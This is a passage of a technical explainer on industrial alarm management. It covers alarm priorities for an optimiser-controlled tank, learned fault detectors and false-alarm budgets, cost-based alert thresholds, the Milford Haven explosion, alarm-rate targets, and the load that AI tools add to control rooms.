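| Condition | Valid only while the optimiser's upper bound is 60% or lower |

The record lists a lost supply as the consequence, although an overflowing tank would be worse. In Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, Nick Sands of the ISA-18.2 committee explains that alarm reviews are based on the consequence the operator can prevent, while safety studies are based on the worst possible one. Overflow would also require the interlock to fail, and Rockwell Automation advises against basing an alarm's consequence on further failures.

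Priority depends on the severity of the consequence and the time available. Rockwell Automation's example grid classes a loss of $50,000 to $500,000 as major, and a response time of 5 to 15 minutes as rapid. Together these give the tank's alarm a high priority. The priority would be medium if the loss were under $50,000, and the highest if someone could be killed. Dunn and Sands say that priority exists only for the operator's benefit. It helps the operator choose which alarm to answer first when several sound together.

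A second alarm at 80% would not give the operator enough time to act at the fastest rise. The operator needs seven minutes and would have less than four. The grid would give this alarm the highest priority, but that would not add any time. Rockwell Automation accepts two high-level alarms on one measurement only if they have different causes, consequences or actions, and here the action would be the same.

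If the interlock tripped but the pump kept running, the alarm for that would be different, because the operator would have to close another valve by hand. Sands puts failed trips among the highest-priority alarms, and recalls an incident in which a safety system failed but there was luckily time to shut another valve.

Control systems can also repeat an alarm. The OPC Foundation describes a setting that returns an alarm to its unacknowledged state if the condition persists for a chosen time. For the tank, setting this to three minutes would remind an operator who had acknowledged the alarm and then turned to something else. Repeating the alarm doesn't help if nobody is in the control room.

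The record includes the last line because of the optimiser. Sands recommends that one person act as guardian of the alarm system and take part in approving every new or modified alarm. At a plant with an optimiser, the guardian should also approve changes to the permitted range. The software could enforce this by rejecting an upper bound above 60% until the guardian has approved a new calculation. Otherwise an engineer could widen the range to save money without realising that the change affects the alarm.

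### Alerts about the optimiser

A high-level alarm detects a problem only after the level has risen. Some failures of the optimiser or its inputs are visible earlier, and others may never affect the level. The tank therefore needs more alerts, each with a recipient and a required action. The numbers in this table are also illustrative.

| Trigger | Recipient | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser has held its target at 60% for 24 hours | Process engineer, by notice | Find out why within a week; review the alarm before widening the range |
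| The optimiser requests a target more than 5 points outside its range | Process engineer, by notice, after an automatic switch to fallback control | Find the faulty input or software before restarting the optimiser |
| No new level reading for 3 minutes, or five identical readings in a row | Operator, by alarm | Use the second gauge to control the level by hand; stop the pump if there is no reliable reading |
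| The level differs from the optimiser's prediction by more than 9 points for three readings | Operator, by alarm | Check the second gauge and the flow meters; look for a leak or stuck valve; switch the optimiser off if the cause is unclear |
| Fallback control has taken over and is holding the level | Operator and process engineer, by notice | The operator notes the change; the engineer finds the cause before restarting the optimiser |
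| Fallback control fails to take over, or cannot hold the level | Operator, by alarm | Take manual control of the outlet valve or stop the pump |

An optimiser that stays at the limit of its range may be working as intended, so the first trigger produces only a notice. The notice is still worth investigating, because the optimiser may be compensating for a slow leak or using the wrong cost for energy. The control system should record both the value the optimiser requests and the value the system allows. A steady request for 61% suggests that a slightly fuller tank would save money. A sudden request for 90% suggests bad data, and the plant should not leave the optimiser in control just because the software caps the request at 60%.

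A missing level reading is more urgent. If the outlet jams while the true level is 60%, the tank reaches 90% in 20 minutes at the fastest rise. The operator and the process need 10 of those minutes, which leaves 10 for the control system to detect that the reading has stopped. A three-minute trigger is well within that limit. Falling back to the conventional controller would not help, because it needs the same reading. Five identical readings in a row are also suspicious, because a working gauge with 3% noise would almost never produce them.

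Comparing measurements with predictions can reveal a fault while every measurement is still within its limits. If 1.2 cubic metres a minute flow into the tank and 0.9 flow out, the level should rise by 3% in ten minutes. If it falls by 8% instead, the tank may be leaking, or one of the instruments may be wrong. The 9-point difference in the table is a detector threshold, and raising it would reduce false alarms but increase missed ones. A small discrepancy that grows over several weeks should go to the process engineer, who may need to retrain the model.

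The urgency of a switch to fallback control depends on what the conventional controls can do. This tank has a level controller that can take over, so a notice is enough. At Yokkaichi, the same switch would need an alarm unless the plant has added an automatic controller for the two valves.

The control system should send all these alerts, because a crashed optimiser cannot report the crash. The optimiser can send it a regular signal, and the control system can switch to fallback control when the signal stops. The control system should also avoid sending several alerts about one fault. A frozen gauge could trigger the stale-reading alarm, the prediction alarm and then a message about fallback control. One of Rockwell Automation's tests for a valid alarm is that it is unique and captures the root cause, so the operator should see the stale-reading alarm first and the others only on request.

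### When a person has too little time

Suppose the plant installs a larger pump that can raise the level by 2.5% a minute. The level can then rise by 25% in 10 minutes, so the alarm must sound by the time the tank reaches 65%. After subtracting 2% for measurement error, 2.5% for the on-delay and 2.5% for the wait between readings, the engineers get a limit of 58%. This limit is inside the permitted range, and the alarm would sound whenever the optimiser held the tank at 60%.

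Sands says that if operators have too little time to respond, the plant may need faster instruments or an alarm limit closer to normal operation, but warns that a limit set too close causes nuisance alarms. Rockwell Automation's rule is to automate the response when the operator has less time than the task requires.

The tank's control system could stop the pump after two successive readings above 72%. If the gauge read 2% low and the wait between readings were as long as possible, the true level would be 79% when the pump stopped. In the 3 minutes that the process needs, the level would rise to at most 86.5%, still below the interlock. Noise could delay the stop by another minute, and the level would then reach 89%.

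This automatic stop should be independent of the optimiser and use a different gauge, for the same reasons as the interlock. The operator would still need a message, but would respond by finding out why the level rose and restoring the supply to the next stage, rather than by stopping the pump.

An automated plant still has to keep to the permitted range. With the optimiser at 60%, random noise would almost never stop the pump. At 65%, noise would stop it about once a week even if the readings were independent, and each stop would interrupt production.

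The other remedy is to narrow the optimiser's range. To keep an operator alarm at 58% with a 10-point gap for noise, the engineers would have to lower the upper bound to 48%. That would leave a range of only 45% to 48%, and probably remove most of the optimiser's benefit. Narrowing can be the better choice for a smaller change. If the new pump raised the level by 1.8% a minute, the alarm limit would be about 66% and the upper bound about 56%. The optimiser would keep most of its range, and the operator would still have seven minutes to act.

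## Learned fault detectors and the budget for false alarms

In the worked example, engineers could check the tank's readings against one another using the simple rule that inflow minus outflow should match the change in level. But a distillation tower may have dozens of instruments, whose readings are related in ways nobody can fully write down. A learned fault detector learns these relationships from records of normal running. It reduces each new set of readings to one or two scores, which rise when the readings no longer fit these relationships, and raises an alert when a score passes the detector threshold.

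### From many signals to one score

The process industries have used principal component analysis (PCA) to detect faults since the early 1990s, according to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026). Engineers take readings from a period of normal operation and scale each signal to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then find the directions, called principal components, along which the readings vary most. Because many signals move together, a few components usually account for most of the variation.

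Suppose a detector has only two signals, a pump's power and the flow it delivers, with a correlation of 0.9. The main component is the direction in which both rise or fall together, and the variance along it is 1.9. The variance at right angles to it is only 0.1. The detector keeps the main component and calculates two statistics:

- Hotelling's T² = Σ tₖ² / λₖ, where tₖ is the position of the readings along component k and λₖ is the normal variance along it
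- squared prediction error = ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the set of readings and x̂ is the closest match that the kept components can produce

If power and flow are both 3 standard deviations above average, T² is 9.5 and the prediction error is zero. The pump is working unusually hard, but power and flow still have their usual relationship. If power is 1.5 standard deviations above average and flow is 1.5 below, T² is zero and the prediction error is 4.5, or 45 times its normal average. Neither signal would exceed an alarm limit set at 3 standard deviations, but together they suggest a worn pump or a partly blocked pipe.

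An autoencoder, a type of neural network, does a similar job. It compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs an approximation of the originals from them. Engineers train it on normal data, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar combinations badly. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed readings. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can learn curved relationships, such as a pump's flow levelling off at high power. Other networks forecast the next readings and use the forecast error as the score.

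The engineers could calculate the tank's 70% alarm limit from the interlock, the rate of rise and the response time, but they cannot calculate a prediction error limit of 4.5 this way, because the error is not a physical quantity like level or temperature and does not show how much time is left. The same physical fault can also produce a different error if engineers add instruments, keep another component or retrain the model on a different month's data. The error does not identify the fault either, so an operator who receives the alert needs to see which signals contributed most to it.

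A detector can also miss a fault that does not affect what it measures in the expected way. Blakely found that a detector based on how fast signals change rated frozen sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones, which always carry some noise. PCA separated the same frozen readings from normal ones almost perfectly. A plant therefore needs detectors that measure different things, and simple checks such as the tank's alarm for repeated identical readings remain useful.

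### Setting the threshold from a budget

Since physics does not determine the threshold, engineers can start from the number of false alerts that operators have time to check. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely calculates that a false-positive rate of 0.1% would then produce about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% about 29. One operator can probably handle 150 alarms a day from all sources, so 29 false alarms would take up about a fifth of that capacity.

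To apply the 0.1% budget, engineers can run the detector silently for 30 days of normal operation and sort the resulting 86,400 scores. If they set the threshold at the 87th highest, 86 scores exceed it. The 30 days should come after the training period, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Blakely set thresholds on the detectors' training data and acknowledges that this may have biased the false-alarm rates by an unknown amount.

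A stricter budget needs more data. A budget of one false alarm a week allows a false alarm on only one in 20,160 decisions, or about 0.005%. A month of normal running would contain only about four scores above that threshold, so a single unusual afternoon could change the threshold considerably. High scores tend to come in clusters, as with the tank's level, so engineers should count separate alerts as well as individual scores. They should also check that the 30 days contained no undetected faults.

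The same false alarm rate can create different workloads because some detectors produce scores more often than others. One of Blakely's neural networks produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scored every reading. At a rate of 0.1%, the network would raise a false alarm about once a week, while ten detectors that each decide every 30 seconds would together raise about 29 a day. The plant therefore has to limit the total number of false alarms for each operator and divide that total among the detectors.

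### From the simulator to the plant

Researchers have tested most fault detectors on simulators, where they can create faults safely and know exactly when each one began. They usually use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993. In 2023, Hartung, Franks and colleagues recommended reconstruction-based detectors after comparing methods on this simulator alone.

Members of the same group have since tested 26 deep-learning methods and 4 classical ones on the simulator and on data from a real distillation plant (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*). The plant, a small pilot plant in Straubing, Germany, had 34 sensors and actuators and ran with water, a mixture of butanol and water, and chemicals called OME. Its faults included clogging, overheating, instrument failures and operator errors, and the researchers caused some of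 them deliberately.

Hartung and colleagues measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged time that is faulty, and recall is the share of faulty time that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the average and three individual results from their supporting tables.

| Method | Simulator | Butanol | OME | Water |
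|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 | 0.859 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.428 |
| PCA | 0.863 | 0.540 | 0.632 | 0.463 |
| LSTM-VAE, a neural network | 0.911 | 0.527 | 0.718 | 0.438 |
| LSTM-2S2-P, a neural network | 0.821 | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.531 |

The average fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 across the three plant datasets. LSTM-2S2-P ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator but first on the butanol and water data, so an engineer choosing a method from the simulator results would have rejected it.

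The plant scores are even weaker than they look. The average method scored 0.54 on the butanol data, while a detector that flagged every moment would score about 0.58 by the ordinary definition of F1, because 41% of the test period was faulty. The comparison is rough, since Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that also accounts for how well flagged periods overlap with faults. The proportion of faulty time affects F1 on the simulator too, and may explain part of the difference between simulator and plant.

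Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to three differences. In the plant, sensor noise was 5 to 20 times higher, faults developed gradually instead of in sudden steps, and the control system partly hid them. If the tank in the worked example developed a slow leak, its controller would close the outlet valve a little to hold the level. The level would look normal while the valve position drifted. A detector for an automated plant therefore needs valve positions and the optimiser's settings as well as process measurements.

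Blakely compared 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm budget of 0.1%, on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The tests used seven kinds of simulated tampering that applied to both. On the simulator, the best classical detector flagged essentially all the affected readings for six of the seven kinds. On the real facility, it still did so for five of those six, but flagged only 6% for the other. The best neural network flagged more than half the affected readings for three kinds on the simulator, but at most 12% for any kind on the real facility.

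The two studies reach different conclusions about which detectors to prefer. Hartung and colleagues favour deep learning because the best deep method beat the best classical one on each set of plant data. But they tested 26 deep methods and only four classical ones, which gave deep learning more chances to produce the top score. The four classical methods averaged 0.548, slightly above the average for all 30. Blakely's comparison gave classical methods a similar advantage, because it included four of them and only two neural networks. Blakely also used one configuration for each detector on both processes, whereas Hartung and colleagues tuned their methods to each data set. A plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes products may gain more from neural networks than Blakely's facility, which was nearly always in steady operation.

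In both studies, the researchers retrained the detectors on the real equipment instead of moving a threshold directly from a simulator, and performance still fell. Blakely also compared two different processes, which may explain part of the drop, and the paper is a preprint whose text and code AI models helped to write. An imported threshold would probably do worse. If the plant's noise is ten times higher than the simulator's, squared errors caused by noise are about 100 times higher, and a detector with the simulator's scaling and threshold would probably raise alerts almost continuously.

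A threshold can fail even when the detector stays in the same plant. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025), a detector trained in one operating mode of the Tennessee Eastman simulator may not work in another. A new optimiser can also change the operating mode, so after installing one or widening its permitted range, engineers need to collect new data from normal operation and recalculate the threshold.

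Public data can help engineers choose which fault detectors to try, but they still have to set the threshold using data from their own plant. *NoBOOM*, the first collection of real chemical-process data for testing such detectors, appeared only in 2025. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

### Thresholds that follow the process

Some processes vary so much in normal running that one fixed threshold will either miss faults or raise false alarms. *Adaptive multi-scale threshold with time-gated evaluation for real-time Fault detection* (Aldrini and Chihi, 2026) describes one such process, a laboratory conveyor that sorts black and white workpieces. A normal cycle took 37 to 48 seconds, and the motor current rose and fell as each station worked.

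They first stretched or compressed the working part of each cycle to 100 points to compare cycles of different lengths. At each point they calculated a moving average μ, which gives recent readings more weight, and set limits at μ ± αP. P is the difference between the highest and lowest readings in a recent window, and α is a small scaling factor. The window shortened when the current became more variable and lengthened when it settled. They averaged the limits from ten healthy cycles and added a separate margin for each station. The detector then compared the moving average of each new cycle with the resulting band and ignored crossings shorter than 0.01 seconds.

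Aldrini and Chihi report detection rates of 98.6% for a blocked carrier, 96.9% for a worn belt and 83.3% for brief disturbances at the milling station, with no false alarms. A moving average alone detected all the worn-belt readings but wrongly flagged 46% of the others. A method that used only the difference between high and low readings detected 16% of the blocked-carrier readings.

These results are much less impressive than they seem. The researchers counted a reading as faulty if it lay outside their own band, so by definition the detector could not produce a false alarm. The 98.6% is the share of out-of-band readings left after they removed the very short crossings. The data set contained only 13 cycles, three of them with faults. On healthy cycles, the moving-average method gave false alarms for 1% of readings and the high-low method for 12% to 75%, while the new method gave none.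 This is better evidence of an improvement, but the researchers had built the band from the same healthy cycles.

An adaptive threshold could also adjust to a slow fault and miss it. Suppose the limits are always 5 percentage points above and below a moving average that gives each new reading a weight of 0.05. If a fault raises the readings steadily, the average eventually rises at the same speed but lags the readings by the drift per reading divided by 0.05. A drift of 0.2 points per reading produces a lag of 4 points, so the detector never raises an alert, however large the total change becomes. In general, limits at a distance h from the average miss any steady drift that is smaller, per reading, than h times the weight.

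The conveyor's detector avoids this problem during operation because its band stays fixed after training. But Aldrini and Chihi recommend rebuilding the band periodically from recent healthy cycles to allow for wear. If belt wear increases the motor current by 1% of its original value each week, the current will exceed a fixed limit 5% above normal in the sixth week and trigger an alert. If the plant rebuilds the band every four weeks and treats the latest cycles as healthy, the current never gets more than about 4% above the latest baseline, so the detector raises no alert even though the current is 52% higher after a year.

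The plant can reduce this risk by keeping the original baseline and comparing each new one with it. If a total change of 10% triggers an inspection, technicians will find the worn belt after the third rebuild, in week 12. A technician should also inspect the equipment before engineers accept recent cycles as healthy, since a lack of alerts is not enough evidence. The fixed alarm limits and interlocks should not change when the detector's band moves.

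### When an alert is worth its cost

A budget limits the number of false alerts but does not show whether an individual alert is worth sending. To decide that, engineers need the probability p that a fault will cause a loss L, the cost c of interrupting someone, and the chance s that the person acts on the alert successfully.

Without an alert, the expected cost is pL. With one, the plant pays c and still suffers the loss if the response fails, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L. The alert is worthwhile when c + p(1 − s)L < pL, which simplifies to:

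p × L × s > c, or p > c / (L × s)

With a loss of $20,000, an interruption cost of $200 and a 0.9 chance of success, the threshold is 200 / 18,000, or about 1.1%. If the chance of success is 0.5, the threshold rises to 2%. For a well-designed alarm, 0.9 is a reasonable starting value because HSE estimates that one response in ten fails.

The rule follows from a table of costs in *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019), one origin of cost-based alarm thresholds. The paper covers business processes such as loan applications and unemployment benefits, and builds on older research into machine-learning decisions whose errors have different costs. Its model can also include an extra cost k for an unnecessary alert, which changes the threshold to (c + k) / (Ls + k). If a needless alert leads the operator to pause a line at a cost of $1,000, the threshold in the first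 example rises from 1.1% to 6.3%.

As well as using the formula, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested different thresholds on past cases held out from the training data and chose the one with the lowest total cost. They also found that it could be cheaper to wait until the predicted probability had stayed above the threshold for several events in a row. In a factory, this is an on-delay, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful response does not fall too much during the wait.

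The cost rule requires a probability, but PCA and autoencoders produce scores. Engineers can estimate the probability by calculating what fraction of past readings with similar scores preceded a fault. Many plants have too few faults to do this accurately, but they can still check whether a false-alarm budget makes financial sense. Suppose a detector raises three false alerts a day and catches one fault a month, giving the plant a 90% chance of preventing a $20,000 loss. Checking the roughly 90 false alerts costs $18,000 a month, which equals the expected saving. At 29 false alerts a day, the checks would cost about $174,000 a month. A higher threshold would remove the least suspicious alerts first, and might make the detector worthwhile if it still caught the monthly fault.

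When the chance of success is low, the plant should also improve the response, because a higher threshold leaves more faults without an alert. If the probability of a fault is 10%, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 saves an average of $800 per alert. When the operator has no realistic chance of acting in time, no threshold helps and the response has to be automatic. The rule is for production losses, and a plant should not use it to decide whether to protect people from an accident.

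The rule also assumes that every interruption costs $200. An alert may cost less than that in a quiet hour, but more if it is the tenth in ten minutes and delays the response to a more serious problem. Frequent false alarms can also make operators slower to respond. The plant therefore still needs to limit the total number of alerts, even if each one appears worthwhile by itself.

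## The Milford Haven explosion of 1994 and the number of alarms one operator can handle

A plant can have a good reason for each of its alarms and still send its operators more than they can handle. This happened at Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, where an explosion on 24 July 1994 injured 26 people. HSE published its investigation report in 1997.

### Five hours of disturbance

On that Sunday morning, a thunderstorm briefly interrupted the refinery's power, stopping pumps and coolers. Lightning also started a fire in the crude distillation unit. Staff shut down most of the affected units but tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.

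One column in the cracker, the debutaniser, separates butane and lighter gases from the petrol. The remaining liquid normally flows through a control valve to the next column. During the disturbance the valve closed and failed to reopen, although the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding liquid into the debutaniser. Once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, where the refinery burns unwanted gas.

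The debutaniser was filling while the column after it was receiving no liquid, which pointed to the shut valve. But the control room screens had no overview of the process that would have made this easy to see.

On its way to the flare, the gas passes through a drum that collects any liquid. The refinery had modified the drum's pumps without assessing all the consequences, and they now emptied the drum more slowly. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe that was not designed to carry it. About five hours after the storm began to disturb the plant, the pipe broke and released around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

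According to a widely repeated HSE figure, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes if they shared the alarms equally. The figure covers only the end of the accident. The operators' best chance to prevent the explosion had probably come earlier, when there was still time to find the shut valve or stop the unit.

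### How justified alarms become unusable together

Most plants review alarms one at a time. A high level in the debutaniser, high pressure in the same column and a high level in the flare drum can each have a cause, a consequence and a required action. But during a large disturbance, one fault can set off all three alarms and many more.

Suppose a control room has 2,000 alarms, each of which sounds on average once every two weeks. No single alarm seems troublesome, but together they sound about 143 times a day, or once every ten minutes. If a power failure then sets off just 5% of them, the operator gets 100 alarms within a few minutes. Reviewing each alarm separately would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how many alarms share a cause.

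According to Human Factors 101, HSE recommended that plants distinguish safety-critical alarms from the rest and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommended screens that give an overview of the process, including, where appropriate, the balance between what enters and leaves each part. Operators needed training in handling unplanned events under stress and clear guidance on when to shut a unit down. A later research report for HSE concluded that the alarm problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry.

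### The numerical targets

That research included a survey of chemical and power plants. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) described the survey while it was still under way. The survey found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. In 1999, the first edition of EEMUA 191 set a target of less than one every ten minutes.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces EEMUA's ratings for normal running and for the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA left gaps between some of its categories, so Reising and Montgomery's study team added the ratings marked with an asterisk.

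| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | Less than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding* |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need complex responses |
| | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with* |
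| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive; the operator will probably stop using the alarm system |

ISA-18.2 later adopted similar values. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds works like a deadband, so counts of 14, 9, 11 and 4 in successive ten-minute periods are one flood rather than two.

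EEMUA and ISA also suggest that about 5% of alarms should be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. An operator who receives 144 alarms a day would then see about seven high-priority ones. During an alarm flood, urgent alarms stand out only if most of the others have a lower priority.

### How strong the evidence is

The HSE survey measured how many alarms operators received, not how many they could handle. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) notes that EEMUA's guidance draws substantially on the HSE research, and shows how one number in the guidance gained authority over time. The original researchers had included a questionnaire for scoring how useful alarms were, and admitted that the score's weights were "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA added a target score in 1999 without repeating that warning. By 2013 the guide had also dropped its own caution that the target came from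 industrial experience rather than theory.

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes during an upset has some independent support. Reising and Montgomery describe an earlier study in which researchers filmed operators handling upsets on a realistic training simulator. They estimated that an average alarm took about 49 seconds to handle, so ten would take 490 seconds, or 82% of ten minutes. Other research suggests that people should not be mentally occupied for more than 80% of the available time, so the limit is about right for average alarms.

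Many alarms take longer than average. The tank alarm in the worked example takes the operator seven minutes, and two such alarms at once would be too many. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* accepts ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

Louisiana State University tested alarm rates for the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research, summarises the results. Students first ran a simulated pipeline with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times were similar up to ten alarms but significantly longer at 20. Grouping the alarms on the screen by priority reduced the delay.

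The researchers then gave professional refinery operators and pipeline controllers 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds, so an operator who spends 26 seconds on each would still have about 40 of the 180 alarms waiting after an hour. A queue began to form at this rate, and the professionals kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

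These results suggest that an experienced operator can handle more than ten alarms in ten minutes, perhaps 20 or 30. But the participants had nothing else to do, whereas an operator in a real upset also has to adjust the process, talk to colleagues and work out what has gone wrong. The professionals also had few high-priority alarms, an average of 1.5 (5%) when 30 alarms arrived in ten minutes. The students, whose alarms were evenly split between priorities, had about 3.3 when only ten arrived in the same time.

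The target for normal running is less well supported by evidence. At 49 seconds each, one alarm every ten minutes takes up 8% of an operator's time, and five in ten minutes would take up 41%. Whether 41% is too much depends on the operator's other work, which the targets do not specify. None of the experiments covered a whole shift. A plant can reasonably treat one alarm every ten minutes as a cautious goal, but the evidence does not show that two would be dangerous.

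### What plants achieve

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, about half the rate in HSE's earlier survey. About a third averaged less than one, and roughly another quarter averaged between one and two. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were more likely to have data available, so the true average was probably higher. But the figures also included upsets and shutdowns, which made normal running look busier than it was.

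Performance at peak times was much worse. All but two consoles exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes at least once, and 24 exceeded 100. The researchers did not record when upsets occurred, so the two best consoles may have had a quiet month.

HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives higher figures. It compares EEMUA's 144 alarms a day with typical rates of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. At 49 seconds each, 1,500 alarms would take one operator more than 20 hours a day.

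The mix of alarm priorities can be equally far from the target. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016) reports that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times their recommended share, which implies 25% to 30% of all alarms. At 144 alarms a day, an operator would get about 40 high-priority alarms instead of seven. This undergraduate dissertation used about three months of alarm data, so it shows what can happen at a plant but not what is typical.

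A few faulty or badly tuned alarms often cause much of the excess. Guy estimated that targeted suppression could reduce the alarm rate by 30%. In another student dissertation, *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, Snelgar (2015) estimated that fixing the worst alarms at a different plant could cut its alarm rate by 40%.

These repairs reduce the average but may do little about floods. An alarm that chatters all night can account for a third of the monthly total without adding to the flood of alarms during a power failure. Averages can also hide bad periods. In Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, a console averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the action level of 18, yet the rate was unacceptable for long periods. A plant therefore needs to count the alarms in every ten-minute period and examine the worst periods separately.

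Reising and Montgomery also examined why some consoles did better than others. They considered 14 factors, including the number of alarms and control valves, the share of alarms that had been through rationalisation, and how often staff checked the most frequent alarms. Few if any of the factors were strongly related to the alarm rate on their own, and a model that combined several explained only a little over half of the variation in that rate. They concluded that plants need continuous measurement and improvement rather than a single fix.

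### Adding AI systems to a full control room

Suppose one operator already receives 144 alarms a day, almost exactly the target rate. The plant then installs three optimisers, ten learned fault detectors and a program that forecasts maintenance needs. The table gives invented but plausible numbers of alerts before and after a review.

| Source | Alerts a day before review | Sent to the operator after review | What happens to the others |
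|---|---|---|---|
| Existing alarms | 144 | 101 | Engineers repair, retune or remove the worst offenders |
| Optimiser status messages | 60 | 0 | The control system logs them |
| Fault detectors | 30 | 10 | The system combines alerts about the same event; process engineers get the non-urgent ones |
| Maintenance forecasts | 15 | 0 | The maintenance planner gets them |
| Requests for approval | 15 | 6 | Engineers approve routine changes in advance, within fixed limits |
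| Total | 264 | 117 | |

Without the review, the operator would get 1.8 alerts every ten minutes. EEMUA would rate that as manageable, but the load would nearly double.

The review leaves 16 new alerts a day, which raises the total from 144 to 160, so the plant has to remove at least 16 old alarms to avoid an increase. The table uses Guy's estimate of 30%, which would remove 43. This may be optimistic for a control room that already meets the target, because its staff have probably fixed the worst alarms. Sending alerts to engineers and planners also gives them more work, and someone has to check that they do it.

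The new alerts need priorities consistent with the old ones. If the suppliers mark all 16 as high priority, about 23 of the operator's 160 messages, or 14%, will be high priority. Each supplier may consider its own product's alerts urgent, so the plant has to assign priorities itself, using the same grid for every system.

Upsets are harder to handle than normal running because separate AI systems react to the same fault. Suppose a cooling-water pump fails and sets off eight ordinary alarms in ten minutes. Each of the three optimisers then sends four messages: its prediction was wrong, it cannot reach its target, it has switched itself off, and fallback control has taken over. Each of the ten fault detectors also raises an alert. The operator has 30 messages instead of eight. Handling them would take more than 24 minutes at 49 seconds each, and 13 minutes even at the professionals' 26 seconds.

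The AI systems have added only 22 messages to the day's total, so the daily average would barely show the problem. To find it, engineers can simulate the pump failure with all the AI systems connected and count the messages that reach the operator.

In this case, the control system could show the eight original alarms and list most of the AI messages under the pump failure. If one optimiser has no working fallback, its shutdown would stay a separate alarm, making nine in total. At 49 seconds each, the operator would need a little over seven minutes to handle them.

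### Suppressing alarms without hiding the fault

Grouping puts several related alarms under one heading. Suppression stops an alarm from sounding under defined conditions. For example, it can silence a pump's low-flow alarm when operators have switched the pump off. Many plants also let operators shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Few consoles came close to the target for upsets with ordinary methods, so Reising and Montgomery expected that plants would need alarm settings that change with the state of the process.

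An expected alarm may have an unexpected cause. After a power failure like the one at Milford Haven, a column that has lost its feed will have a low level, so an engineer might suppress low-level alarms downstream until the plant has recovered. But a low level in the column after the debutaniser was also a sign that the valve between them was shut. A rule that suppressed this alarm as a normal effect of the power failure would have hidden one of the most useful clues.

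The rule should use a measurement that stays correct when the valve's reported position is wrong, such as the flow between the columns. The reported position itself would not have solved this, because the control system wrongly showed the valve as open. If the valve is reported as open and liquid is available but none is flowing, the system should raise an alarm about the contradiction.

A time limit on suppression also helps. If flow normally returns within eight minutes of a restart, the system can suppress the low-flow alarm for ten minutes and then sound it if flow has not returned. This is safe only if the operator's response can wait ten minutes. The high-level alarm on the tank in the worked example leaves the operator no spare time in the worst case, so the plant should not suppress it while the pump is running.

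Engineers should not rely on one operator's opinion to decide which alarms to hide. Atkinson asked 13 qualified operators to rate the same 28 alarms during a simulated upset, using EEMUA's usefulness questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no reliable agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A smaller group's agreement in another scenario was 0.20. Both scores are below the 0.67 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Eleven of the 13 operators said that one alarm required action, but another operator called the same alarm a nuisance. The low scores may partly reflect a poor questionnaire, but they also show that one operator may use an alarm that a colleague wants to remove.

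Before turning on a suppression rule, engineers can run it on records of past upsets and list every alarm it would have hidden. For each one, they need to check whether it was the first or only sign of a separate fault. They should also test the rule on faults the records don't contain, such as a second valve sticking during a power failure. Once the rule is in use, operators need a list of the alarms it is hiding, and those alarms should return automatically when the conditions for suppressing them end.

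Some upsets will still produce more than ten alarms that each need a prompt response. The plant then has to automate some of the responses, bring in a second operator or shut the unit down earlier, because hiding some of the alarms would lower the count without reducing the number of responses needed.

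## Toyota's andon system: what happens when an alert is not answered

Even when a plant keeps its alarm rate manageable, an operator who is busy, absent or unsure may leave an alarm unanswered. Toyota's assembly lines deal with this through the andon system, named after a Japanese paper lantern, in which a worker's call for help also starts a countdown to an automatic stop.

### From the call to the stop

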